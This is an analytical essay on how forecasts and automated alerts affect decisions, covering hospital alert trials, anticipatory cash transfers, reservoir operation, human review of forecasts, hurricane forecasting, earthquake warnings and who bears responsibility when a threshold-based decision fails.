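Alerts for acute kidney injury are a useful test of how much accuracy matters. Software sends one when a blood test shows that a patient's creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, has risen enough to meet the definition of kidney injury. The alert therefore detects an injury rather than forecasting one, and is almost always right by definition.

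In 2021 F. Perry Wilson and colleagues published a trial of such alerts with 6,030 patients at six US hospitals. Within two weeks, 21.3% of patients with alerts had died, started dialysis or developed worse kidney injury, compared with 20.9% of those without. At the two non-teaching hospitals, which treated 765 of the patients, 15.6% died with alerts and 8.6% without. The review *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* reports that dialysis and progression of kidney injury did not explain the difference in deaths, and that Wilson and colleagues considered the harm real and proposed several mechanisms, including unnecessary intravenous fluids.

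Extra fluid could kill a patient with a weak heart without making the kidneys look worse, so the explanation fits the results, but it is still a guess made after they were known. Two hospitals are also too few to show that teaching status was the reason, since they could have differed from the other four in many ways. Still, the excess deaths were unlikely to be due to chance alone, and they are a reason to doubt that an accurate alert can do no harm.

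Earlier studies of kidney alerts had been more encouraging. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* found that seven of ten non-randomised studies reported better outcomes for patients, while the three randomised trials suggested less benefit and possible harm in some groups. This gap is to be expected, because hospitals that introduce alerts often improve other things at the same time, and disappointing results may go unpublished. The gap is a reason to discount the COMPOSER and TREWS results somewhat.

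The most impressive randomised result comes from CONCERN, a system that warns staff when a patient's condition is getting worse. It looks for signs of worry in nurses' records. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* explains that nurses write their concerns in places where other staff rarely look, such as the comments on a chart. Rossetti and colleagues tested CONCERN by randomising hospital units in two US health systems. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) reports a 35.6% lower risk of death and an 11.2% shorter stay with CONCERN.

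An effect that large deserves some suspicion. Few treatments reduce deaths by a third, and this one was only a coloured marker on a screen. Amusa and colleagues note that other improvement work may have been under way at the same time. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about a quarter, although the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, had listed them among the bad outcomes that the system should reduce. This increase may explain why fewer people died, if the warning led doctors to move patients sooner.

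Lin and colleagues found a similar result in a Taiwanese trial of a model that predicts the risk of death from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. They randomised 15,965 hospital patients and, in one group, sent the report and a warning to the responsible doctor. After 90 days, 3.6% of that group had died, compared with 4.3% of the other. Among patients with a high-risk result, the death rate was 31% lower. A warning can only help the patients it flags, so a benefit spread evenly over all patients would have been more suspicious. Taj and colleagues nevertheless treat the concentration of the benefit in one subgroup as a reason for caution.

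In the largest staged introduction, an American health system switched on a warning of patient deterioration at 19 hospitals, one after another, with nurses screening the alerts remotely. Of 43,949 hospital stays that reached the alert threshold, 15,487 were at hospitals that had already started. Taj and colleagues report a 16% lower risk of death within 30 days for those stays than for the rest (95% interval 10% to 22%). The health system did not randomise the order, so better-organised hospitals may have gone first.

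There is much less evidence on language models. Taj and colleagues found only one trial, which tested GPT-4, now several generations old, with 50 doctors working on written cases. The task was diagnosis rather than forecasting. Doctors who had GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of the nine studies tested an agent that recommends actions from a forecast.

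### Cash, crops and reservoirs

Trials outside medicine have to separate the value of a forecast from the value of whatever comes with it, such as cash. In July 2020 the World Food Programme sent about $53 each to some 23,000 households in Bangladesh shortly before a flood peaked. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) found that these households were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar households that the agency had not managed to pay.

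That comparison has two problems. First, the households that the agency couldn't reach may have been worse off to begin with. Randomisation would solve this. Second, even in a randomised trial, a family with $53 will usually eat better than a family without it, whether or not anyone forecast a flood. To test the forecast, a trial must compare early money with the same money paid later. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers for Climate Resilience* (Balana et al., 2023) made this comparison in northeast Nigeria and found that households paid before the flood took more precautions than those paid afterwards.

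In *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 250 villages in India to receive a forecast of when the monsoon would arrive, an offer of insurance against a late monsoon, or neither. Among farmers who received the forecast, those who had expected an earlier monsoon planted less land, while those who had expected a later one spent more on inputs such as seed and fertiliser. Insurance also raised spending but did not change which crops farmers chose, which suggests that the forecast worked by informing farmers and not just by making them more willing to take risks.

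A forecast can change almost every decision and still have an average effect close to zero. If half the farmers plant 20% less land and the other half plant 20% more, the total stays the same. To detect these opposite effects, a researcher has to ask the farmers what they expect before giving them the forecast, as Burlig and colleagues did. The same would apply to a hospital score that leads doctors to treat some patients more and others less.

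Reservoirs allow a cleaner test than either. Lake Mendocino in northern California stores water for dry months and keeps space free to catch floods. For decades, fixed rules set how much space operators had to keep at each time of year, regardless of the weather forecast. After a storm in December 2012, they released water to restore that space, very little rain followed, and a year later the lake was close to empty. Forecast-informed reservoir operation lets operators keep the extra water when no large storm is forecast and release it when one is.

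In the dry winter of 2020, the US Army Corps of Engineers allowed the operators to depart from the old rules in this way. The lake ended up with about 14 million cubic metres (19%) more water than it would otherwise have held. Engineers could work this out without a control group because they measured the water flowing in, which did not depend on the operators' decisions, and could calculate how much the old rules would have required the operators to release.

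The calculation shows the benefit better than the risk. Engineers learn little from a dry winter about what happens when the reservoir is fuller than the old rules allowed and the forecast misses a large storm. They can replay old storms to study this, but the record contains few extreme ones, and missing just one could cause serious harm. Similarly, a few quiet seasons at the town's barrier would show how many closures the system avoids, but not how it handles the most dangerous floods.

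### Why some alerts may have worked

No trial here randomised the features that might separate the successes from the failures, so what follows is conjecture. One possible explanation is how closely clinicians and developers work together. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* credits close collaboration for much of TREWS's advantage over Epic's model. It may be right, but it compares a study of prompt responses to TREWS with tests of how well Epic's model forecasts, and these measure different things.

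Another possibility is that an alert helps when it gives new information to someone who can act on it. This would explain an odd contrast between CONCERN and the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which both relied on signs that staff were already worried. Epic's model used doctors' own orders, so its alerts mostly repeated what those doctors already suspected. CONCERN passed nurses' worries on to doctors who might not have read the notes. The pharmacist in the trial of Epic's model may likewise not have known what the doctors suspected. A signal that counts as leakage when we measure a forecast's accuracy may therefore still be useful to someone who hasn't seen it.

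The response to a forecast also has to help the patient. Earlier antibiotics and a bed in intensive care can save a patient in danger, but a brief dip in blood pressure may not need treating, and extra fluids can do harm. A well-organised hospital may also have little left to gain. However, it is easy to fit these explanations to a dozen results after the fact, and some results fit them badly. In SCREEN, a simple alert notified nurses of vital signs that they had mostly recorded themselves, and the adjusted death rate still fell.

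A hospital group could test whether it matters who receives the alert by using one model and one threshold on every ward and choosing at random whether the alert goes to the doctor, the nurse or the pharmacist. The forecasts would then be equally accurate in all three groups, so any difference in deaths would come from what people did with them.

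## What human review adds and how to organise it

At the barrier, the forecasting system with a 10% threshold sends 28 alerts a season, of which 8 are true and 20 are false. If the crew follows every alert, the season costs the town 480,000. Suppose a duty officer checks each alert first. Rejecting a false alarm saves the 10,000 cost of a closure, but rejecting a true alert lets in a flood that costs 100,000, a net loss of 90,000.

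| What the officer does | False alarms rejected | True alerts rejected | Cost for the season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every alert | 0 | 0 | 480,000 |
| Rejects 15 alerts, one of them true | 14 | 1 | 430,000 |
| Rejects 16 alerts, two of them true | 14 | 2 | 520,000 |
| Makes no mistakes | 20 | 0 | 280,000 |

To break even, the officer has to reject nine false alarms for every true alert they reject. This follows from the cost-loss rule, under which the officer should reject an alert only if they put the chance of a flood below 10%, given everything they know. The alerts are right 29% of the time, so rejecting one at random costs the town about 18,600 on average.

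The officer's time also costs 500 per review, or 14,000 for 28 reviews. An officer who wrongly rejects one true alert has to reject at least 11 false alarms for the reviews to be worthwhile.

Even if the officer judged every alert correctly, the town would still pay 280,000, compared with 100,000 under perfect foresight. The difference comes from the two floods the system missed, which an officer who sees only alerts can't catch because there is nothing to review on those days.

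### What a person can know, and what checking costs

The best argument for human review is that people have information the model lacks. The officer may know that a boat hit the gauge this morning, that the dam operator has just called, or that a ship is stuck between the gates. A person can also stop a system that has clearly gone wrong, such as one that treats test messages as real warnings.

Review also takes time. In the second row of the table, the officer accepts seven true alerts. If waiting for the officer makes one in ten of the resulting closures fail, the town loses 70,000 on average, which is more than the 50,000 that the review saved. The delay cancels the benefit once about 7% of the closures fail.

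The officer's judgement can be biased too. Someone who took the blame for a needless closure last week may be too quick to reject the next alert. Or the officer may defer to the software every time, in which case the town pays 14,000 a season for a review that doesn't change any decisions. It therefore takes evidence to know whether people improve on a forecast in practice.

### When people improve on a forecast

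In a 2009 study, Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four supply-chain companies. At three of them, planners' adjustments made the forecasts more accurate on average. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often made the forecasts less accurate. Downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones, which were more often in the wrong direction.

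This may be because planners made large changes when they had specific news, such as a lost customer, and small ones when they only had a feeling. The upward errors seem to reflect optimism about sales. A flood officer may well have the opposite bias, so the town shouldn't apply the finding about direction. But it could sensibly ask for a written reason for every change and discourage small ones.

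*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but it did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The average hides a large split. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lost 0.54. One team used the same set-up for several tasks, and two of them show the pattern:

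| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. In the hotel result, people working with the AI scored 69%, while accepting every AI output would have scored 73%. They scored lower because they overruled the AI when it was right more often than they corrected it when it was wrong. Automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output too readily, therefore doesn't explain the result, although people often blame it for results like this. Automation bias does harm when someone who would have caught an error accepts the machine's output instead, so their knowledge is wasted.

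These averages warrant some caution. They are slightly biased against the combinations, because picking the better of two measured scores favours whichever was lucky. Results also varied enormously between experiments, and the AI systems dated from 2023 or earlier. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance, and their small average gain could be due to chance.

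Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well they and the AI performed together. Deployers shouldn't assume that an explanation will make a weak reviewer useful.

### Hurricane forecasters and DeepMind

The US National Hurricane Center provides a test of human review outside the laboratory. Its forecasters consult a range of models and issue an official forecast of each storm's track and intensity (maximum wind speed) every six hours. In 2025 those models included AI models for the first time, including one from Google DeepMind. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) scores the 2025 forecasts, and Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives figures for 2026 up to 6 September.

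| Forecast | Official forecast against DeepMind's |
|---|---|
| Atlantic track, 2025 | DeepMind slightly better from 12 to 72 hours ahead |
| Eastern Pacific track, 2025 | DeepMind better from 48 to 120 hours ahead |
| Atlantic intensity, 2025 | Official better at 12 and 96 hours, otherwise about level |
| Track in the Atlantic and Pacific, 2026 | DeepMind up to 30% better at five days |
| Intensity in the Atlantic and Pacific, 2026 | About level |

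The Center's forecasters could see DeepMind's forecast before issuing their own, so the table compares an AI model with people who had access to its forecast. The track results resemble those for the hotel reviews. The forecasters could have matched DeepMind by copying its track, but their changes increased the average error.

The 2026 lead may shrink when the Center scores the whole season. Successive forecasts for the same storm share errors, so a few storms can dominate the average. The Atlantic had only ten named storms and one hurricane, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). However, the Pacific was unusually busy, and DeepMind also led in 2025.

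Part of the gap is deliberate. Local 10 explains that the Center gives up some accuracy for consistency, because officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that swings every six hours. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind had the smallest track errors, but its forecasts jumped around while the official track moved steadily east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

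Consistency is valuable, but software may be able to provide it without a person. If a model's track tends to swing west and then back east, the next run will predictably undo part of the last shift. Averaging recent runs would then reduce both the swings and the errors. The Center could test whether its forecasters still improve on a smoothed version of DeepMind's track.

The evidence for human skill is better when storms strengthen very quickly. In Cangialosi and colleagues' comparison of the 2023 to 2025 seasons, official forecasts caught more of these episodes than the models did, and had a better balance of hits against misses and false alarms. But DeepMind's model was available only in 2025, so the result mainly shows that forecasters did better than older models.

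Forecasters also decide which models to trust. Local 10 rated the European weather centre's AI model worse than simple climatology at predicting hurricane intensity, and a forecaster who knows this can ignore its intensity forecasts. But HCCA, the National Hurricane Center's statistical blend of models, corrects for known biases automatically, and it had the best intensity forecasts of 2026 up to September.

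Dan Brown, who runs the Center's forecasting operations, says in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that human specialists matter more than ever, and that they use live aircraft and satellite data to judge a storm's current structure. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett also rejects the idea that AI will replace them. He says the official forecast is more skilful than any individual model, but this was not true of track forecasts in 2025. Because both men are describing their own organisation's work, the forecast scores deserve more weight than their statements.

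A sensible division of labour would have forecasters start from the best available track and change it only for a stated reason. They could then spend more time on rapid strengthening and on explaining the danger to the officials who order evacuations.

### Alerts that nobody answers

Hurricane forecasters have hours to study a handful of storms, while hospital staff have many more alerts and much less time. Staff can stop responding after too many useless alerts, which is known as alert fatigue. The best-known example involves Epic's sepsis model. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* gives the same figure for Yale, where the model sent more than 140,000 alerts in the first ten months of that year, or about 460 a day.

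AgileMD, which promotes a rival tool called eCART, reports that Yale's nurses complete a screening or worry assessment for over 90% of the patients eCART flags. This figure isn't comparable with the 13% acknowledgement rate, which counts alerts rather than patients. If each patient sets off eight alerts and a nurse answers one of them, staff have acknowledged about 13% of the alerts but attended to every patient. Staff may also have read some alerts without clicking the button to acknowledge them.

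Ignoring such alerts can be reasonable because checking them takes time. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports on a 2021 test of the model's first version. Staff who checked each patient only at the first alert would have had to evaluate 15 patients to find one with sepsis. Checking again at every high score to find patients who would develop sepsis within four hours raised that number to 109. At five minutes a check, staff would spend 75 minutes on each case found with the first approach and about nine hours with the second.

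The alerts may also come too late to help. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023, again with version 1 of the model. Only 7.6% of alerts were correct within a six-hour window, and the median lead time was zero minutes.

Alert fatigue can set in even when a model works as designed. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 patient arrived, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* points out that accurate alerts can also be disruptive when staff are short. A ward full of very sick patients can produce more correct alerts than its staff can answer.

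Alert fatigue can remove most of a system's value. If the barrier crew responded to a random 13% of the 28 alerts, the forecasts would save the town about 68,000 a season instead of 520,000.

Automation bias is more likely when a system is usually right. If a reviewer checks 40 recommendations a shift and one in 1,000 is wrong, the reviewer will see an error about once every 25 shifts. After a month of correct recommendations, the reviewer will probably not be checking very carefully.

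### Nurses between the software and the ward

Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, kept most alerts from its Advance Alert Monitor software away from the ward. The software is designed to give 12 hours' notice when a hospital patient's condition is likely to get worse. Kaiser introduced it in stages at 19 hospitals, which later had fewer deaths among flagged patients.

*What do we do after the pilot is done?* describes how Kaiser changed the system after a pilot at two hospitals. Kaiser removed the alert displays from ward staff's dashboards and sent the alerts to a team of remote nurses. When an alert arrives, one of them reads the patient's record and contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital. The two review the case together, and the rapid-response nurse then consults the doctor about treatment or palliative care. Afterwards, the remote nurse monitors the record to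 check that the hospital follows the agreed procedure.

Assigning nurses solely to review alerts addresses alert fatigue. Kaiser Permanente (2020) says that this screening spares bedside staff unnecessary interruptions. The reviewing nurses also learn to recognise false alerts and have time to read the patient's record properly.

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020), the study of the staged introduction, compared having the full programme with not having it, so we can't tell from it how much of the fall in deaths came from the screening. The remote nurses' follow-up, or simply having a clear procedure, might matter more. Kaiser could test this by sending a random half of the alerts straight to the rapid-response nurse.

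The method also depends on having 12 hours' warning. A 20-minute screening uses less than 3% of that time, but it would be useless for an alert that arrives as the patient collapses.

### Choosing what reaches the reviewer

Having a person check every forecast costs too much, and on many days the check wouldn't change the decision. For the barrier, the most useful reviews are often of forecasts near the alert threshold. On 26 days a season, the event probability is between 2% and 10%, so the system sends no alert, but one of those days brings a flood. Reviewing all 26 would cost 13,000. If the officer spots the flood, the town still comes out ahead even with up to seven needless closures on the other days. Checking only alerts would never catch this flood, because the system doesn't send one that day.

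Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a general rule for sending a case to a person. Let *q* be the chance that the software's output is right, *L* the loss from an error, *c* the cost of a review, and *r* the chance that the output is still wrong after review. Accepting the output loses (1 − *q*)*L* on average and reviewing it costs *c* + *rL*, so review is cheaper when

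*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*

Suppose an agent drafts a town's orders for sandbags. A wrong order costs the town 10,000, a human check costs 200, and 1% of checked orders are still wrong. A person should then check any order that has less than a 97% chance of being right. If a wrong order costs only 1,000, that threshold falls to 79%. No single threshold therefore suits every decision, and the rule works only if the agent's confidence is calibrated.

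The number of cases per shift also needs a limit. Suppose a review takes ten minutes on average and one nurse is always on duty. In the simplest queueing model, where alerts arrive at random, the average wait is ten minutes at 24 alerts per eight-hour shift. At 43 alerts per shift, the nurse is busy 90% of the time and the average wait is nearly an hour and a half. Yale's 460 alerts a day would take about 77 hours a day to review, or almost ten nursing shifts.

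When there are too many cases to review, the deployer can merge repeated alerts for the same patient, send a different kind of case to review, or hire more reviewers. Raising the threshold is the easiest fix, but at the barrier, raising it from 10% to 30% would remove one true alert for every five false alarms.

### What the reviewer sees, and when

A reviewer who sees only "flood risk 16%, close the gates" can do little except trust it. Lonkar recommends showing a compact set of evidence with each output: the original source, any rule the software applied to it, the confidence, and the result of any consistency check. At the barrier, this would include the latest gauge reading and its age, a second gauge, the rainfall forecast, and the event probability from the last few runs. The officer could then see that only one of the two gauges had recorded an apparent 10 cm rise in the river.

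The evidence matters even more with language-model agents, which can produce a persuasive summary of a mistaken plan. In the failed runs Wang and colleagues examined, evidence of the mistake was usually on record before the failure. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the fault. A reviewer should therefore see both the agent's account and the observations that conflict with its conclusion. The action should also wait until someone has dealt with any flagged problem.

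The record should show who changed what. *Phorecaster 365* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026) describes a design for drug-sales forecasts in which the software keeps the original value and planners sign each adjustment. If a forecast is missing or malformed, the software keeps it out of the plan or substitutes an approved fallback. The paper reports no results from real use, but a study like Fildes and Goodwin's would be impossible without the original values.

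A harder choice is whether reviewers should give their own judgement before seeing the forecast. Suppose the officer and the model each forecast the river's peak with a standard error of 0.3 m. If their errors are independent, the average of the two forecasts has a standard error of 0.21 m. If the officer sees the model's figure first and repeats it, the standard error of the average stays at 0.3 m.

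Judging first takes longer, and it helps less when both forecasts use the same information. If the officer relies on the same rainfall forecast and the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging cuts the standard error only to 0.28 m. Judging first is probably worth doing for a few important decisions with hours to spare, but not for 40 alerts a shift. Alternatively, the officer could supply only facts the model lacks, such as the state of the gates, and software could combine them with the forecast.

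### Silence, and stopping an action under way

Every system with a reviewer needs a rule for what to do when the reviewer doesn't answer. At the barrier, leaving the gates open after an unanswered alert costs 28,600 on average, while closing them costs 10,000, so the gates should close if nobody has replied by the crew's deadline. For an agent that orders supplies, it is usually safer not to place the order if nobody replies.

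The town can also let the crew start closing while the officer checks the alert. Suppose that cancelling a closure in its first hour costs 2,000. An officer who cancels 14 false alarms and one true alert adds 30,000 to the season's bill of 430,000, excluding the officer's time. The total is then 460,000, compared with 480,000 for following every alert, and the review no longer delays needed closures.

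This works only if someone on duty has the authority to cancel and a way to do so. Anyone on the crew should be able to stop a gate that is about to hit a ship. Calling off the whole closure is a bigger decision, because it leaves the town exposed, so it should belong to a named officer with a deputy. Stopping isn't automatically the safe choice, as it usually is for a train. And if an agent sends the instructions, the cancel button has to reach the gates directly and not depend on the agent obeying. (The reviewer's legal duties are a separate matter, as is the blame that may follow.)

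### Measuring the reviewer

The presence of a reviewer says nothing about how well the review works. Lonkar proposes counting four results: machine errors that the reviewer corrects, machine errors that the reviewer accepts, correct outputs that the reviewer needlessly changes, and unresolved cases that the reviewer passes to someone else. Here are the counts for the officer who saved the town 50,000, with no cases passed on:

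| | Officer rejects | Officer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 false alarms | 14 errors caught | 6 errors accepted |
| 8 true alerts | 1 correct output spoiled | 7 correct outputs kept |

The officer caught 70% of the errors but wrongly changed 12.5% of the correct outputs. These percentages alone don't show whether the review was worthwhile, because cancelling a correct alert costs nine times as much as letting a false alarm through. Planners use the term "forecast value added" for the improvement that a step makes to the forecast it received. They usually measure it in accuracy, but the town can measure it in money. The review added 50,000, or 36,000 after paying for the officer's time.

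The review should also do better than simply raising the threshold. Raising it to 30% rejects about as many alerts as this officer does, and it costs the town 120,000 a season. The officer's decisions cost far less, which suggests that the officer knows something the event probability doesn't include.

One season is too short to be sure of that. An officer who loses one true alert in eight on average will lose two or more in about a quarter of seasons, and will look harmful in those seasons. The town would need roughly 50 true alerts, which would take more than six seasons, to reliably tell this officer from one who loses two in eight on average.

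A flood agency can learn faster how well its officers review forecasts by giving several of them the same past cases with the outcomes hidden, as long as they don't recognise the famous floods. The cases should include forecasts known to be wrong, because otherwise a 100% approval rate could mean either that the system is very good or that the officer isn't reading the forecasts. Comparing the officers' answers also shows how much a decision depends on who is on duty.

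The town can also test the officer's judgement in a silent trial. For a season, the crew follows every alert while the officer records which ones they would have rejected. The gauge on the river side shows which alerts were true, so the town can check the officer's decisions without risking a flood from a wrong rejection.

### When there is no time for review

An earthquake warning goes out after the shaking has started somewhere else, so people have only seconds to act, and checking the warning would leave them less time. Railways therefore let software slow the trains. BART, which runs rapid transit around San Francisco, gets shaking data every second from more than a hundred stations. Its server signals trains to slow down when the calculated intensity passes a set level, according to BART's *Earthquake Safety*. In the drill announced in BART's *October 16* (2025), trains were to slow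 automatically to 27 miles an hour and then stop briefly.

After BART's trains brake automatically, people take over. The control centre checks for alarms and damage, and drivers inspect the track at reduced speed. Drivers can also brake by hand if they think the automatic response is too gentle, according to Streetsblog California's *Is BART Ready for the Big One?* (2016). The same article reports that 33 Japanese bullet trains braked automatically in the March 2011 earthquake. It credits the system with preventing any loss of life, though nobody can know how many trains would otherwise have derailed.

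The response can also vary with the strength of the shaking. When a magnitude 5.2 earthquake struck near San Diego in April 2025, the Los Angeles commuter railway Metrolink automatically stopped three trains on one line. Passenger Transport's *Metrolink's Earthquake Warning System Proves Life-Saving Potential* reports that several trains on other lines only slowed down or received a message.

These systems can be badly wrong. On 4 December 2025 ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's West Coast warning system, issued an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. Phones as far away as San Francisco received the warning, according to a New York Times report on California congressman Kevin Mullin's website. ShakeAlert's operations lead told the radio station KQED that it was the first completely false alert the system had delivered.

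USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) confirmed that the alert was false and gave a preliminary explanation while the agency was still investigating. The software had apparently misread signals from five seismometers as one earthquake. Three gave false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the processing centres, a fourth had malfunctioned, and a fifth had picked up local noise in a town. The software's safeguards against such signals were insufficient.

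Three of the five stations shared a fault, so the five together were weaker evidence than they seemed. If the software had counted stations on the same failing link as one, its total would have been three instead of five. That might have been too few for an alert, though stricter rules would also delay some warnings of real earthquakes.

People reviewed the alert only after it had gone out. FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* reports that staff on watch around the clock checked the data and withdrew it. A quick correction limits the confusion but can't undo what people did in the first few seconds, though a train that slowed for no reason can speed up again.

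Automatic action is easiest to defend when a useful review would take longer than the lead time, a needless action does far less harm than a missed event, and staff can quickly reverse it. Slowing a train meets all three conditions. Closing the barrier needlessly also does far less harm than missing an event, but the crew usually has hours to decide, so lack of time seldom justifies leaving people out. An agent's order for a million sandbags meets none of the conditions.

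The deployer should also limit how many sites can act on the same data, make the software check for shared faults, and have someone watching who can step in. If the software can't verify its data, it should fall back on an action chosen in advance.

Evidence that review does harm can also justify automation. If careful testing showed that the town's officers typically rejected two true alerts for every 14 false alarms, the town should stop asking them to approve closures, even when they have hours to decide. They could still inspect the gates and report faults.

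Proving that the software itself is reliable enough takes a lot of data. By Lonkar's formula, a deployer that wants 95% confidence in an error rate below one in 1,000 needs 2,995 independent cases without an error. The Dutch ministry reportedly had the same error rate in mind for humans when it let a computer close the Maeslant Barrier. At the Thames Barrier's average of about five closures a year, 2,995 closures would take some 600 years. Operators of rarely used barriers therefore have to rely on simulations, tests of each part and practice closures, none of which fully reproduces a real storm.

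## Who is responsible for acting or not acting

Suppose the forecast gives a 9% chance of a flood tomorrow, and the rule is to close the barrier above 10%. The crew leaves it open, and the river floods the low road, costing the town 100,000. The loss occurs even though the forecast was calibrated, the threshold gave the lowest average cost, and the crew followed the rule.

Who decided, who must explain the decision, and who bears the loss are separate questions. The town council decided months earlier, when it set the threshold. The duty officer can explain what the screen showed at 18:00, but only the council can explain why a 9% chance was not enough to act on. The residents of the low road bear the loss, unless a law, a contract or an insurance policy shifts it to someone else.

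Any threshold will allow some losses of this kind. In the example season, the 10% threshold let two floods through. If courts blamed someone for each one, the council would have a reason to lower the threshold to 2%, which would stop one more flood but raise the season's cost from 480,000 to 640,000.

### The officer, the town and the software company

The argument for blaming the person who acts is that they have the last chance to prevent the harm. A duty officer who can see that a boat has hit the gauge knows something the council and the software company don't. An officer who never has to answer for a decision also has little reason to check the gauge. But the argument depends on how much control the person has, and a nurse who gets 40 alerts in a shift has no real chance to prevent the harm.

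The deployer is the best party to hold responsible by default. It makes more of the decisions that matter, including where to set the flood mark and the threshold, how many officers to employ, and what they see. It also receives the savings and can insure itself more easily than an officer can. However, it usually can't inspect the model. Hundreds of hospitals installed the first version of Epic's sepsis model before a university team showed how much the model relied on doctors already suspecting sepsis.

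A developer can find a fault once and fix it everywhere, but it has less reason to look for faults if it never pays for the harm they cause. However, the developer doesn't know how much harm a closure would do in this town, and a council that sets a foolish threshold can't reasonably blame the developer that calculated the probability.

All three can be right at once, because one party's blame doesn't reduce another's. An officer who ignored a broken gauge is no less careless because the software also failed to detect it. Shares of compensation, however, must add up to the loss, and they need not reflect how badly anyone behaved.

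### Too little blame, or blame in the wrong place

In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that nobody is to blame for the harm some machines do. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control it. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict what it will do, and the usual grounds for blaming them are missing.

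Matthias's premise that a system's behavior can't be predicted fits some forecasting systems better than others. A river model with fixed parameters doesn't change after installation, and whoever set the threshold could foresee that it would sometimes miss a flood. An agent that saves lessons from one holiday to use at the next is closer to what Matthias had in mind. Even then, somebody chose to use a system they couldn't predict, and people are often held responsible for such choices, as dog owners are when they couldn't predict whom their dog would bite. Daniel Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, adds that holding people responsible is more flexible than the argument assumes, and includes asking for reasons as well as blaming.

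According to these replies, someone should answer for deploying the system, but that person may have been careful. The residents then have a loss and nobody to blame for it. Strict liability, which makes someone pay without proof of fault, can compensate the residents but doesn't show that anyone was to blame.

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, described the opposite mistake, in which people blame someone who had too little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the nearest operator similarly absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and whose pilots received much of the blame. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot had switched off, and the pilots, suddenly flying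 by hand, stalled the aircraft.

Operators sometimes cause disasters, and a careless officer could use the phrase to avoid blame. To decide whether an operator is at fault, we have to ask what they could have done with the time, information and authority they had. Australian courts spent years on this question after a flood in Brisbane.

### Wivenhoe Dam, January 2011

Seqwater, a public body, owns the Somerset and Wivenhoe dams above Brisbane. Somerset releases water into Wivenhoe, which releases it towards the city. The dams are used for both water supply and flood control, which conflict because storing more water leaves less room to hold back a flood. About half of the river's catchment lies below Wivenhoe, so the dams can't hold back water from that area.

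Four engineers took turns running the dams during floods. Two of them, Mr Malone and Mr Tibaldi, worked for Seqwater, and a third worked for the State of Queensland. The senior engineer, Mr Ayre, worked for SunWater, another public body, which had a contract with Seqwater.

The engineers followed a manual, which the New South Wales Court of Appeal's *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021) describes in detail. The manual's strategies depended on how high the engineers expected the water to rise. At low predicted levels, they were to try to keep the downstream bridges open. At higher levels, the first priority was protecting the city from flooding, and above a predicted 74 m it was protecting the dam. The manual required them to use the best available rainfall forecasts in these predictions.

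Releasing water early would close some country bridges but reduce the risk of flooding a city. This is a cost-loss problem, but the manual gave only levels and priorities, and the forecasts gave rainfall ranges without probabilities. The four-day forecast was a coloured map of Australia on a 50 km grid.

Experts later disagreed about what the map implied. They estimated that rain already on the ground would bring 159,000 to 168,000 megalitres into the dams over the four days from the start of 8 January. With the forecast rain added, their estimates ranged from 468,000 to 1,048,000 megalitres. Mr Malone estimated that Wivenhoe had about 790,000 megalitres of space left at 5 pm on 7 January. An engineer would therefore have foreseen a problem only if they used the forecast, and even then it depended on how they read the map and how much rain they thought the ground would absorb.

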